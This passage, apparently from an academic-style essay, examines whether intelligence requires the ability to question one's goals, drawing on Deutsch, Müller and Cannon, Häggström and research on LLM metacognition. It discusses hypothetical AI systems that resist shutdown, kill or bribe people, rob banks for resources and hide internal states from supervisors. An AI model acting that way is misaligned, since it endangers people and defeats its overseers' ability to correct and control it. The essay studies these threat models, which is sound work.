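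Each side is right about a different kind of machine. If the kitchen robot's goal is to store whatever the household wants stored, a complaint that it has put the cat's dinner in the refrigerator is evidence of a mistake, and a good reasoner would act on it. If its goal is to put every container on the counter into the refrigerator, the same complaint gives it no reason to stop. Loosemore's argument therefore works only for the first robot. The remaining dispute is about which kind engineers are likely to build, and a definition of intelligence can't settle that. Engineers also have to set the goal before the machine is clever enough to help them get it right.

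The fourth premise is also doubtful, because a mind can have a blind spot in one area and still learn a great deal elsewhere. Stanovich and West's students could presumably reason well about many things, but they judged the same evidence differently when it concerned their own country's car.

### What language models know about their own mistakes

Loosemore had in mind machines that reason from explicit statements by fixed rules. He expected safer machines to work more like neural networks, in which many small influences combine to produce a result. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so research on whether they notice their own errors is relevant to both his argument and the two definitions.

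*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on metacognition in large language models. It divides metacognition into monitoring, such as judging how likely an answer is to be right, and control, such as changing strategy as a result. It also warns that researchers use the term loosely, sometimes for any system that revises its output.

Calibration is one way to measure monitoring. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. But a model can be well calibrated without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The first claims 70% confidence every time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The second claims 90% confidence in every right answer and 60% in every wrong one. Its average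 confidence of 81% makes it overconfident overall, but anyone who rechecks its less confident answers will find all the mistakes.

Psychologists call the second model's strength metacognitive sensitivity. One way to measure it corrects for how good the model is at the task itself:

M-ratio = meta-d′ ÷ d′

d′ ("d-prime") measures how well the model distinguishes correct from incorrect options when it answers. Meta-d′ measures, on the same scale, how well the model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′, so if d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.2, the M-ratio is 0.6. A ratio of 1 means the model's confidence captures all the information it used to answer, while a lower ratio means it captures only some of that information.

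The result depends on how researchers measure confidence. Liu and colleagues report M-ratios of about 0.62 to 0.92 when models state their confidence in words or numbers. Other experiments, on small open models, found ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05 when researchers calculated confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to their own output. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differed, but it suggests that models may have better information about their errors than they report. The scale is part of the problem, since over 75% of responses fell on three values when researchers asked models for a number from 0 to 100. A scale from 0 to 20 worked better.

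Models are good at some of the skills involved in noticing and correcting their own errors. On a few tasks, such as predicting the results of American football games, their confidence was a better guide than people's to which answers were right, although these tests often had fewer than 50 examples. GPT-5 was about as good as people at describing how much weight it gave to different factors in a decision, while the earlier GPT-4o was not. Models can also predict better than chance whether they will succeed at a task.

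Models are worse at learning from their results. Across several tasks, they were mostly overconfident and, unlike people, had trouble lowering their confidence after performing badly. In debates they became more certain as the argument went on, and both sides could end up highly confident of winning, even though they could not both be likely to win.

Models are worse at controlling their reasoning than at monitoring it. Liu and colleagues describe experiments in which a model's internal activity contained information about how hard a problem was, but the model did not change its approach. Models also struggle to judge when to continue with a problem and when to move on. In tests of digit manipulation, long chains of reasoning made models more accurate but worse at telling which of their answers were right. When researchers told small models to reflect, the models corrected some mistakes but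 introduced new ones.

These results count against Loosemore's fourth premise. A system can be very capable and still fail to act on evidence of its own mistakes, and its ability to judge itself can vary by subject. The results also give him some support, because overconfidence led AI agents to make poor decisions. Failures of self-correction do harm performance, but not enough to have stopped models from becoming much more capable.

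Many of these experiments used models that newer ones have since overtaken. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, could hardly have got its perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 without dropping wrong guesses about the games' rules. Language models already show some metacognition without any special design, so Conway-Smith goes too far in writing that it is widely regarded as still missing from AI and that engineers will have to build it in explicitly.

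Some researchers think that models only imitate the self-correction in the human writing they were trained on. Under the goal-achievement definition, this doesn't matter as long as the model corrects its errors. Someone who holds the reflective definition might want more than the right behaviour, but would then need a test that separates real reflection from perfect imitation. Liu and colleagues find that researchers have not even agreed on what metacognition in a language model is.

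There is better evidence that self-correction is useful. Liu and colleagues describe a method that stops a model when there are signs it has reasoned enough, which shortened the reasoning by almost 35% with very little loss of accuracy. Training that rewarded models for judging their own performance accurately also made their stated uncertainty match their actual uncertainty more closely. However, the same skills could undermine supervision, because a system that can monitor and adjust its own internal states may be better at hiding them.

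### Agents that manage their own learning

Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that AI agents will need their own metacognition to keep improving. An agent would have to know what it can and can't do, plan what to learn and how, and evaluate whether its way of learning works. At present, human designers do most of this. Liu and van der Schaar expect fixed, human-designed procedures to fail in two situations. The first is when an agent moves to a new kind of task. For example, training an agent on its correct answers suits mathematics, where someone can check the answers, but may not suit learning fine movements. The second is when the agent improves, because its ability to produce solutions can outgrow its ability to check them.

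The AI system STaR attempts problems and trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers, but people decide everything else about how it learns. Voyager, which plays Minecraft, keeps track of its skills and chooses what to learn next, but it always learns in the same way. It did better than a version that followed a curriculum designed by experts. Generative Agents are simulated characters in a small virtual town who reflect on their experiences and change their plans.

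Three systems built for such different purposes can't establish that agents improve more when they manage their own learning, and Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that this needs systematic study. Their most direct evidence is Voyager's success against the expert curriculum. If they are right, an agent can't become highly capable unless it can correct its methods of learning, so this kind of reflection would count for even more under the goal-achievement definition than the kitchen robot example suggests.

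Almost everything in their proposal concerns how a system pursues its goals, rather than how it chooses them. Voyager chooses which skill to learn next, but its designers decided that it should explore and acquire skills. Generative Agents comes closest to changing its aims, since a character may reflect on its experiences, discover an interest in academic research and spend its days differently as a result. But the system's task is still to simulate believable human behaviour, whatever interests its characters develop.

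## Whether open-ended thinking requires the freedom to choose aims

*Generative Agents* fixed its agents' purpose in advance. Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), argues that nobody could build a general intelligence that way. He thinks a mind that can solve any kind of problem must also be able to change any of its aims, including those its makers gave it. If he is right, the two definitions agree about the most capable machines, because a machine that could never question its goal of making paperclips would eventually meet a problem in making them that it could not solve.

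### Guesses, criticism and people

Deutsch uses "thinking" only for processes that can create understanding, meaning knowledge that explains something. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people create this knowledge by guessing and then criticising their guesses. For example, a child who watches an adult cut a groove in wood and put dry kindling in it has to guess what the groove is for. Most first guesses are wrong, so the child also needs a way to find and replace the bad ones.

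Deutsch says that updating probabilities can't produce new guesses, because it only adjusts or chooses among the ones already available. AIXI avoids the problem by starting with every computable hypothesis, but a real machine has to come up with new ones as it goes.

On this account, thinking is a search through a space of ideas too large to search exhaustively, and nobody sets the target beforehand. "Objectives are ideas like any others," Deutsch writes, and a thinker creates and improves them during the search. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch says that if asked to solve a physics problem, he might come back a year later with a solution, without one, or to say that the problem is insoluble.

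Deutsch concludes that a general intelligence would be a person. He argues that if everything that thinks creates knowledge in the same way, we need ideas such as culture, disobedience and morality to understand any thinking being, so he calls them all people. He also draws on the theory of computation, in which a universal computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough memory and time. He thinks the brain is a universal computer. If so, a human being with better hardware could think anything an artificial mind could. He therefore compares creating a general intelligence to raising a child, and regards forcing it to work for us as slavery.

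Deutsch's argument from computation does not show that open-ended thinking requires the freedom to choose aims, because a universal computer could run either a mind that questions its aims or a planner that never does. He therefore needs his account of knowledge to show that such a planner would be bad at solving new problems.

### A chess player who may decline to win

In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Siskin summarises a talk in which Deutsch said that, as a computer program, "AI is the opposite of AGI". His main example is chess, where every position has a finite but enormous tree of possible continuations. A chess engine searches this tree for a continuation that leads to checkmate or, failing that, a draw. According to Deutsch, every improvement since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from cleverer ways of confining the search to promising branches. The goal never changes,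 and the program evaluates every branch by it.

A general intelligence could also learn to win at chess, but it might decide not to. Halfway through a game, it might choose the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or invent a different game. It might improve because it enjoyed playing, or borrow an idea from another interest. A chess engine can't have any of these thoughts, and Deutsch says this inability is "the very means by which it plays chess".

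He therefore expects that engineers will have to abandon their usual method of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. In an earlier essay, *Creative blocks*, he wrote that what distinguishes human brains "cannot be specified" in the way that other attributes of a program can. He doesn't think anyone could test for disobedience either. His example is a compulsory school course in disobedience with an exam at the end of term, where not turning up would presumably count in a pupil's favour.

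The example shows the difference between a narrow program and a general one, but a general mind can decline to win without changing its final goal, as Müller and Cannon's adult does when she lets a child win. A paperclip maximiser might also lose on purpose to please an opponent who could supply it with wire. Deutsch needs the stronger claim that a mind able to think about anything will run into trouble if all its thinking serves one final goal.

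### The argument in steps

Deutsch doesn't number his premises, but his argument is roughly this:

1. A general intelligence can keep solving problems that nobody foresaw.
2. Nobody can know in advance which ideas an unforeseen problem will require.
3. A mind that is unable to consider some ideas will therefore eventually meet a problem it can't solve.
4. Aims are ideas like any others.
5. Forcing a mind's creativity into one channel makes it worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties.
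6. A general intelligence must therefore be free to choose and change its aims, so a machine that could only ever want paperclips would not be one.

He supports the second and third steps with an example from the history of energy. Nobody in 1900 who wondered how to meet the demand for electricity in 2000 would have said that the answer lay in the uranium atom. A machine built without the ability to think about uranium could never have invented nuclear power. This is a good argument against limiting what a mind can think about.

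Pinker accepted that a creative machine would need unlimited access to knowledge, but asked, "why would it need no constraints on goals?" Deutsch replied that a creative machine in 1900 would have had to choose between steam, electrochemistry and solar energy. To make that choice, he said, it would need to be able to change its values, or it would get stuck once it had explored everything its original values allowed.

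But steam and solar energy are both means of producing electricity. A machine whose final goal was electricity could switch from one to the other. It could also drop a rule of thumb such as "prefer cheap fuel" if the rule didn't help. It would never have to evaluate whether electricity was worth having. The example therefore supports the freedom to change instrumental goals, which a paperclip maximiser already has.

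The remaining step, the fifth, is a factual claim about minds, and Deutsch's evidence for it is prehistory. He argues that early humans had brains capable of innovation but produced almost none for hundreds of thousands of years. He thinks this was because their cultures trained children to dread any new behaviour, so everyone grew up with the same aim of avoiding punishments and getting rewards. In his account, this diverted their creativity into a "monomaniacal channel" and left them unable to solve unexpected problems. Deutsch points out that they did not convert the planet to serve their aim, as the hypothetical paperclip-making AI does.

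If Deutsch is right about these cultures, they suppressed new tools as well as new purposes. A paperclip maximiser would adopt any new tool that made more paperclips, so we can learn little from prehistory about the effect of a fixed final goal by itself. Deutsch's explanation of the long stagnation is also uncertain. He notes the writer Matt Ridley's emphasis on how larger populations speed up progress, but replies that population has never been the biggest factor, and compares ancient Athens with the rest of the world.

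Deutsch also says that the impairment grows as the channel narrows, which he considers fortunate for civilisation because its enemies will be less inventive than free people. But a machine that lost a tenth of its ability by being single-minded might still be far more capable than its opponents. Deutsch includes "mentally warped" AGIs among the possible weapons of civilisation's enemies, so he doesn't think impaired minds are harmless.

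### Considering an aim and adopting it

Deutsch requires two things of a general intelligence. It must be able to consider any idea, and therefore any aim. Its objectives must also be its own, meaning it can adopt new aims and give up old ones. His uranium example supports only the first requirement.

A historian may understand the crusaders well enough to explain every decision they made, yet have no wish to capture Jerusalem herself. A paperclip maximiser would have to understand human aims in a similar way to bargain with people or deceive them. It could also consider the idea that paperclips are pointless, and work out how a machine that believed this would behave, without adopting that machine's aims.

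Curiosity is the best reason to think that adopting other aims matters. People sometimes make useful discoveries while pursuing a question for its own sake. In 1900, a machine that investigated only what seemed likely to produce electricity might have ignored uranium, which a physicist fascinated by radioactivity would have studied.

A machine with a fixed goal could partly make up for this by reserving some of its resources for research with no obvious use, as governments and companies do. But it would have to guess how much to reserve, and someone who loves a subject may notice things that a dutiful investigator misses. It could build a helper that was curious for its own sake, but it would then need to make sure that the helper's interests never replaced paperclips as the goal, and those precautions might limit what the helper discovered. A fixed final goal could therefore make the machine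 worse at discovery, though Deutsch gives no way of estimating how much worse.

Freedom to adopt new aims doesn't guarantee good ones. Deutsch expects some AGIs to be criminals, just as some people are, though he thinks most will be decent if they grow up as full members of an open society. So even if general intelligence requires the ability to change aims, an AGI whose aim is to make paperclips might consider giving it up and decide to continue.

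### Telling the machine that its goal is bad

A simpler argument that a paperclip maximiser wouldn't be intelligent comes from an online discussion. Any intelligent machine must understand abstract ideas, or it couldn't hold a conversation. It can therefore understand the claim that it would be good for it to stop making paperclips. Suppose it hears this from someone who has already told it 100 billion things, each of which it has verified as at least 99.999% likely to be true. It will almost certainly believe this claim too, and stop. On this argument, a machine that couldn't follow such simple reasoning would not be intelligent in any meaningful sense.

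The speaker's record is less decisive than it sounds, because someone who is wrong once in every 100,000 statements will make a million mistakes in 100 billion. The machine might also notice that the speaker has an unusually strong interest in being believed about paperclips. It could check the earlier statements, but it isn't clear how it would check the one about paperclips.

But suppose the machine does believe it. Its response then depends on what "good" means. If "good" means that stopping would lead to more paperclips, the machine can see that this is false. If it means that people would be better off, the machine can agree and carry on, because it doesn't want people to be better off. It might even accept that stopping is right and still have no desire to do what is right. Pinker traces this separation between a system's goals and its ability to compute back to the philosopher David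 Hume.

People sometimes behave like this too. Someone can read a book about factory farming, accept every argument in it and then order a steak. She probably feels some discomfort, because most people want to be good, or at least to think of themselves as good. Moral arguments usually appeal to a motive that the listener already has. An AI system might acquire a similar motive from human writing, in which case the argument could persuade it. But it would then stop because of something it wanted, and not simply because it understood what someone had said. (If there are moral truths that would move anyone who grasped them, understanding might be enough, but the argument doesn't show that there are.)

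The person who proposed the argument conceded that it was not conclusive, since the machine could understand the claim and dismiss it as absurd. But they thought a mind capable of abstract reasoning wouldn't do this in practice, because such minds seem to treat claims about what is good like any other factual claims. They also thought that maximising paperclips was too complicated a goal to program directly into a machine.

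The reply was that nobody would have to program the goal directly. Evolution produced humans who roughly pursue the goal of having children, and training could similarly produce a machine that pursues paperclips. The person who replied agreed that nobody was likely to create a paperclip maximiser by accident, but worried about goals that are easier to specify, such as gaining as much knowledge as possible. The two therefore disagreed mostly about which machines people will build.

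### Theorems proved with a fixed target

Deutsch's factual claim is easier to test now than it was in 2019. Companies train language models partly on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, the method he said engineers would have to drop. If this training prevented creative thinking, the models should fail at problems that require new ideas. Mathematics is a fair test because Deutsch has said that people create mathematical knowledge the same way they create knowledge of physics or psychology.

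Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, gives its length as more than 250,000 pages.

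The goal was as fixed as checkmate, because Lean's checkers either accept a proof or reject it. But generations of mathematicians had failed to reach it, and nobody knew which ideas would work. In that respect, the problem resembled producing unlimited electricity in 1900. A system trained largely on testable objectives helped overcome difficulties that nobody could have listed in advance, so such training doesn't prevent a system from contributing to very creative work.

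Claude had human help, however. Bernhard Riemann posed the problem, and Alpöge took part in the work from the start. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge, who describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". People played a similar part in other recent results. OpenAI had released more than 300 mathematical results by early October, and Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, points out that people gave the systems the problems and the history of earlier work on them. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

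Deutsch could therefore say that the freedom to choose aims was still there, in Alpöge's mind. He gave a similar answer in Patel's 2022 interview *David Deutsch*. Patel suggested that a program trained on financial history to make a trillion dollars on the stock market would surely be powerful, even if it wasn't a general intelligence. Deutsch replied that the valuable thing would be the programmer's idea about how to look for profitable trades.

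Patel objected that modern systems aren't like the chess engines of the 1990s. AlphaZero began as an almost blank neural network and still learned to win. He asked whether a similar network that learned from financial history could fairly be said to have worked out the right trades. Deutsch answered that this was possible in chess "but not in the economy", where most value comes from creating knowledge. Someone had to have the idea that a smartphone would be worth having, when most people thought it wouldn't work. An AGI could have had that idea, he said, "but no AI could".

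Patel's objection is now stronger, because Alpöge's guidance can't account for the whole proof if Claude got ahead of him before it was finished. Deutsch could reply that proving a theorem is like chess after all, since both have exact rules and a fixed goal. But then one of the hardest kinds of human thinking would require no more freedom than chess does, and a machine with a fixed goal could be extremely inventive.

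Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", and some of his defenders say that this is philosophy and doesn't need to be testable. A critic replies in *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense* that the theory predicts that only people will ever be capable of open-ended explanation. Results like Alpöge's are therefore relevant to the theory. They don't refute it, because proving one theorem isn't open-ended explanation, but they have narrowed the range of things that only a person can do.

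### Choosing which problem to work on

Deutsch's smartphone example is still relevant because it concerns a new aim, not a new way to reach an old one. Häggström (2026) describes a similar argument in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*. Less than a week after the Riemann news, a fellow researcher told him that AI is incapable of genuine creativity, which is why no AI has independently come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts.

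That may be fair to his colleague, but Deutsch said in 2019, well before AI could prove famous theorems, that a general intelligence would choose its own objectives. The colleague's standard is too demanding, because hardly any human has posed a question as important as Riemann's either. Ordinary researchers also have to decide what is worth working on, and that ability is easier to test.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts' labels on 60% of the pairs, or about 55, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Someone tossing a coin would get 46 right on average and 55 or more about 4% of the time, so even the best model's result is weak evidence that it could judge the proposals at all.

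In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang (2026) reports rerunning the test in November. Two newer models scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had just earned a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, scored below chance. The models had become much better at reaching a goal but not noticeably better at judging which research was worth doing.

Deutsch would expect this gap, but a simpler explanation is that companies have much less to train on, because a computer can check a proof in minutes, whereas it may take years to find out whether a research project was worthwhile. The labels are also only opinions, and the human figure of 77% suggests that people often disagree with them. It would count against Deutsch's explanation if models improved after more training on experts' choices while their final goals stayed fixed, and in its favor if they remained close to chance despite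 plenty of such training.

The test also keeps the final goal fixed, because every proposal is meant to make AI safer. It measures how well a model chooses between means, as Deutsch's machine would have had to choose between steam and solar energy. A system that chose means poorly would also score lower under the goal-achievement definition. *TASTE* therefore gives some support to Deutsch's doubts about training on testable objectives, but little evidence about whether a mind must be able to question its final goals.

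In September 2025, Deutsch joined live from Oxford while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was speaking in Berlin, as TelecomLive's *Would that be enough to convince you* describes. Altman asked whether Deutsch would be convinced that a future model, GPT-8, was a general intelligence if it worked out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum physics. The model would also have to tell the story of how it did it "and why it decided to work on that", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*. Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

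In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch says that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations", and that we know people are general intelligences by telling their story. Windows Central objects that a model could solve quantum gravity without being good at much else, but Deutsch was more interested in the model's story than in its breadth.

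The scientific half of the test no longer seems remote. VentureBeat includes "a candidate framework for quantizing gravity" among the results that AI systems helped produce in November 2026, although a candidate framework is not yet a solution. The other half is harder to assess, because a language model can write a convincing account of why it chose a problem even if a person gave it the problem. Examiners would need to look at the model's instructions as well as its account.

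A paperclip maximiser could pass this test honestly. It might decide to work on quantum gravity to look for a new source of energy for its factories, solve the problem and explain exactly why it had chosen it. Deutsch might still refuse to call it a general intelligence, since it would have made every choice in order to make paperclips. But then he would be rejecting it because of its final goal, even though it had solved the kind of problem he thought such a goal would prevent it from solving.

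## Whether the argument for AI risk uses the word in two senses

Müller and Cannon think the usual argument that AI is an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, uses "intelligence" in one sense in its first premise and in another in its second. People who fear a paperclip maximiser could answer Deutsch that their argument never needed it to be a general intelligence, but Müller and Cannon think it did.

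Most critics of that argument have made their case in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, name the paper by Müller and Cannon as one of the few scholarly exceptions. It reconstructs the argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI could realistically be built, and people would be unable to control it.
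2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

The first premise is what Müller and Cannon call the singularity claim, and the second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. They think both are true if we read each in the right way, but they object that the right readings use "intelligence" in different senses, which would make the argument invalid.

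An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. An invalid argument can look valid if a word changes meaning partway through. For example, every old gas boiler has a pilot, and every pilot needs a flying licence, but it doesn't follow that old gas boilers contain something that needs a flying licence.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds people "in virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence, and they take it to include reflection on goals, because people can reflect on their goals. But the orthogonality thesis concerns only instrumental intelligence, which an agent could have without reflecting on the goal it was given.

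Müller and Cannon argue that treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence doesn't rescue the argument. A superintelligent machine would then have both, so both premises would seem to apply to it, but the orthogonality thesis would still hold only for the instrumental part. The rest of general intelligence might rule out some goals. Similarly, any degree of physical strength can go with a fear of heights, and a good roofer needs to be strong, but a good roofer can't be afraid of heights, because something other than strength that the job requires rules it out.

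The argument therefore works only if "intelligence" has a single sense that makes both premises true. Müller and Cannon doubt the second premise if the word means general intelligence throughout. People sometimes examine their goals, change them and act on the new ones, so a machine that surpassed people at everything should be able to do so too. They doubt the first premise if the word means instrumental intelligence throughout, because a system that only looks for means to a given goal may never become dangerous enough.

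### Stepping off the board

The doubt about the first premise depends on the idea of a frame, the set of considerations an agent treats as relevant to the problem at hand. The program AlphaGo plays the board game Go far better than any person, and its successor AlphaZero is also superhuman at chess, but neither threatens anyone. A program of this kind has no information about the world beyond the board, so Müller and Cannon ask how it could ever begin to consider other environments.

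*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post by the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, goes further, arguing that people define a chess program's goal relative to the moves it searches, so the goal has no meaning outside them. More computing power would therefore only make the program better at chess.

The post responds to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had described a far more dangerous chess player. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a robot whose utility function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. If someone unplugs the robot, it will win no more games, so it has a reason to prevent this. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to kill him, and nothing in its utility function counts against doing so. More computing power would also help it win,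 as would money for chess books and tutors, so it has reasons to break into computers and rob banks.

Müller and Cannon point out that the chess-playing robot is dangerous only because it can think about more than chess moves. They say the same about Stuart Russell's example of a robot that realises it "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". They ask why a machine that can work out that its power supply is relevant to winning would stop before it "realises the relevance of reflecting on goals". They call the line between these two realisations "arbitrary".

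Müller and Cannon use a foot soldier and a general to illustrate the difference between working within a frame and changing it. The soldier's problem stays roughly the same, but the general has to keep working out what the problem is before she can look for a solution. They say we miss this difference if we describe both simply as solving problems.

They are right about the difference, but the general in their example changes only her instrumental goals. Deciding that the war was unjust and resigning her command would be something else. Their dilemma requires that a mind able to change its instrumental goals could also make that kind of decision, and the example doesn't show that.

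### The thoughts of AlphaGo+++

Müller and Cannon also imagine AlphaGo+++, a massively improved AlphaGo with superhuman instrumental intelligence, and list fourteen thoughts it might have. The first four concern bribing the opponent, staying switched on, dominating the world and killing everyone. The other ten include thoughts about honour, promises, suffering and whether some goals are better than others. According to Müller and Cannon, people who accept the argument for existential risk have to hold that the machine could have the first four thoughts but not the other ten. They doubt that any mind could be limited in this way.

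Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that "accessible" has two meanings. A proposition is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can think about whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. All fourteen thoughts must be weakly accessible to a superintelligent machine, because people can consider them and the machine can do everything people can.

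Greater intelligence can, however, make a proposition less accessible in the strong sense. Häggström's example is the proposition that the moon is made of green cheese. A very intelligent agent can consider it as easily as anyone else, but is less likely to accept it, because it is false. So if AlphaGo+++ never concludes that killing all humans has negative utility, its intelligence may be the reason. To an agent that wants only to win at Go, he says, "negative utility" means winning fewer games, so killing everyone has a utility of exactly zero if all else is equal, including the number of wins.

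This is an odd way to read the sentence. When a vegetarian tells a butcher that killing animals is bad, the butcher doesn't take "bad" to mean "bad for sales". AlphaGo+++ would presumably know what people mean by such words, and Häggström considers this too. If "negative utility" means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the machine can accept the claim and carry on, as a paperclip maximiser could. (He admits that his reply would fail if there are moral truths that move any mind able to grasp them.)

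In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung makes the same point without redefining any words. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning, so it allows for a machine that is excellent at moral reasoning but has no goal of acting on it.

The disagreement is partly about what Bostrom's thesis means. Müller and Cannon take it to deny any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. When they invited criticism of their paper online, one of them wrote that a machine to which the thesis applies, as they interpret it, cannot even consider whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. A reader answered that agents can consider whatever they like without being motivated by it. Bostrom's wording supports the reader, because he mentions only levels of intelligence and final goals, and a machine that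 can reflect on its goal still has one.

The table sorts six of the thoughts on the list by whether they would help a machine whose only goal is to win at Go.

| Thought | Supposed status | Would it affect the machine's plans? |
|---|---|---|
| I can't win if I am turned off | Accessible | Yes, it would protect its power supply |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances | Accessible | Only if it is true, and the machine may need people to run the power stations |
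| Dominating the world may involve suffering and violate rights | Inaccessible | Yes, because people who suffer are likely to resist |
| Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones | Inaccessible | Yes, because conflicting goals waste effort |
| Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal | Inaccessible | Only when a reputation for honesty is useful |
| Some things are more important than my winning at Go | Inaccessible | Only as a fact about what other people believe |

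The division that Müller and Cannon attribute to their opponents is arbitrary, because several of the supposedly inaccessible thoughts would be useful to the machine. But their opponents don't need that division. They can say that the machine may have any of these thoughts, and that each affects its plans only so far as it bears on winning. This distinction between means and ends applies in the same way to all fourteen thoughts.

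### A game with everyone's life at stake

In the online discussion, one critic invented a story to show how the list would look to a person with only one aim. In the story, you learn that someone has locked every real human being, including your children, in secret prisons. You are in a simulated world, and the people around you have no feelings. You are playing White in a game of Go. If you win, all the prisoners go free, but if Black wins, they will all be tortured forever. You are certain that all this is true.

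You would bribe Black if you could, and do whatever was necessary to stay alive until the end of the game. You would want power over anyone who might help Black. You would keep promises to the simulated people only to make them more useful. You would find it absurd to suggest that winning honourably is better than winning by bribery. If someone said that some things are more important than winning at Go, you would ask what could be more important than this game.

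The player in this story is an ordinary person with general intelligence, yet her thoughts are much like those supposedly available to AlphaGo+++. She can still think about honour, but it doesn't affect what she does because so much depends on the game. However, she wants to win for the sake of other people, and she would stop if she learned that the prisons were empty. The story therefore shows that a general intelligence can be ruthlessly single-minded about a means, but not that one could want to win at Go for its own sake. The critic accepted that the story was only a way to help people imagine such an agent.

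### Is all intelligence instrumental?

The story gives some support to Häggström's main reply, that the argument for existential risk needs only instrumental intelligence. Every step the dangerous machine takes, from earning money to deceiving its owners, serves its goal. If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both premises, the word has the same meaning throughout. Häggström adds that he would be "hard-pressed to suggest any aspect of intelligence" that doesn't serve some goal, so he will treat all intelligence as instrumental until someone finds a clear counterexample.

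That last claim is weaker than it looks, because almost any ability can serve some goal. The ability to question one's final goals could serve a person who wants to live well, for example, but it wouldn't follow that it serves a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, or that the machine could have this ability and keep its goal. But the argument for existential risk doesn't depend on the claim. It requires only that the abilities that make a machine dangerous are instrumental, even if there are other kinds of intelligence.

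Häggström also denies that being more flexible about their goals makes people more intelligent than the machine. He suggests that people try out different aims because they don't know what they want, whereas the machine does. Another critic compares a person with a lost walker who keeps checking the mountains to work out which way to go. A map and a satellite navigator would make most of that thinking unnecessary. In this comparison, a machine with a built-in utility function has had the navigator from the start.

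This comparison assumes that the navigator has the right destination. If a walker wonders whether she should be going to this village, no navigator can answer her question. Under the reflective definition, asking it is part of intelligence, and Häggström's account of human confusion gives people who hold that definition no reason to abandon it. His account does explain why the machine could reach its destination without asking the question.

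### Does finding new means require judging ends?

A simple calculation shows how a machine could widen its frame without judging its goal. Suppose a Go program gives a win a utility of 1 and anything else 0. The expected utility of an action is then the probability that it leads to a win, and the program follows the rule

choose the action *a* in A that maximises P(win | *a*)

where A is the set of actions it considers. At first A contains only two moves, with a 55% and a 60% chance of winning, so the program makes the second. Now add two actions that aren't moves at all. Renting more computers would raise its chance to 75%, and bribing the opponent would raise it to 95%. The program offers the bribe. Its frame has become much wider, but the rule and the utilities are the same as before, and at no point did it evaluate whether winning was worthwhile.

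"Responsible Intelligent Systems" accepts that if a program's search covers actions outside chess, we can expect it to find the tactics that Omohundro describes. For example, if someone taught chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, they should not be surprised if it killed its opponent. The paper argues that the objection begs the question, since somebody would first have to give the program this wider range of actions. But people do build systems that can act outside a single game, and the wider range of actions doesn't include any ability to judge goals.

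Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes the wider frame in terms of what a system knows. A system has "strategic awareness" if the models it uses for planning are good enough to predict the effects of gaining and keeping power. Such a system could answer questions like "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as people can. Strategic awareness comes in degrees and is knowledge of causes and effects, so a system could have a great deal of it without knowing whether more computing power would be good for anyone.

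But the calculation leaves out how the program thinks of the bribe in the first place, which is the hardest part. Nobody can list every fact that might be relevant to a game of Go. Philosophers call the difficulty of working out what is relevant the frame problem. In *Philosophy of AI*, Müller quotes Jerry Fodor's name for its most general form, "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". A machine that could solve it would need an open-ended sense of what matters, and it is reasonable to ask whether a machine could have that sense without being able to apply it to its own goal.

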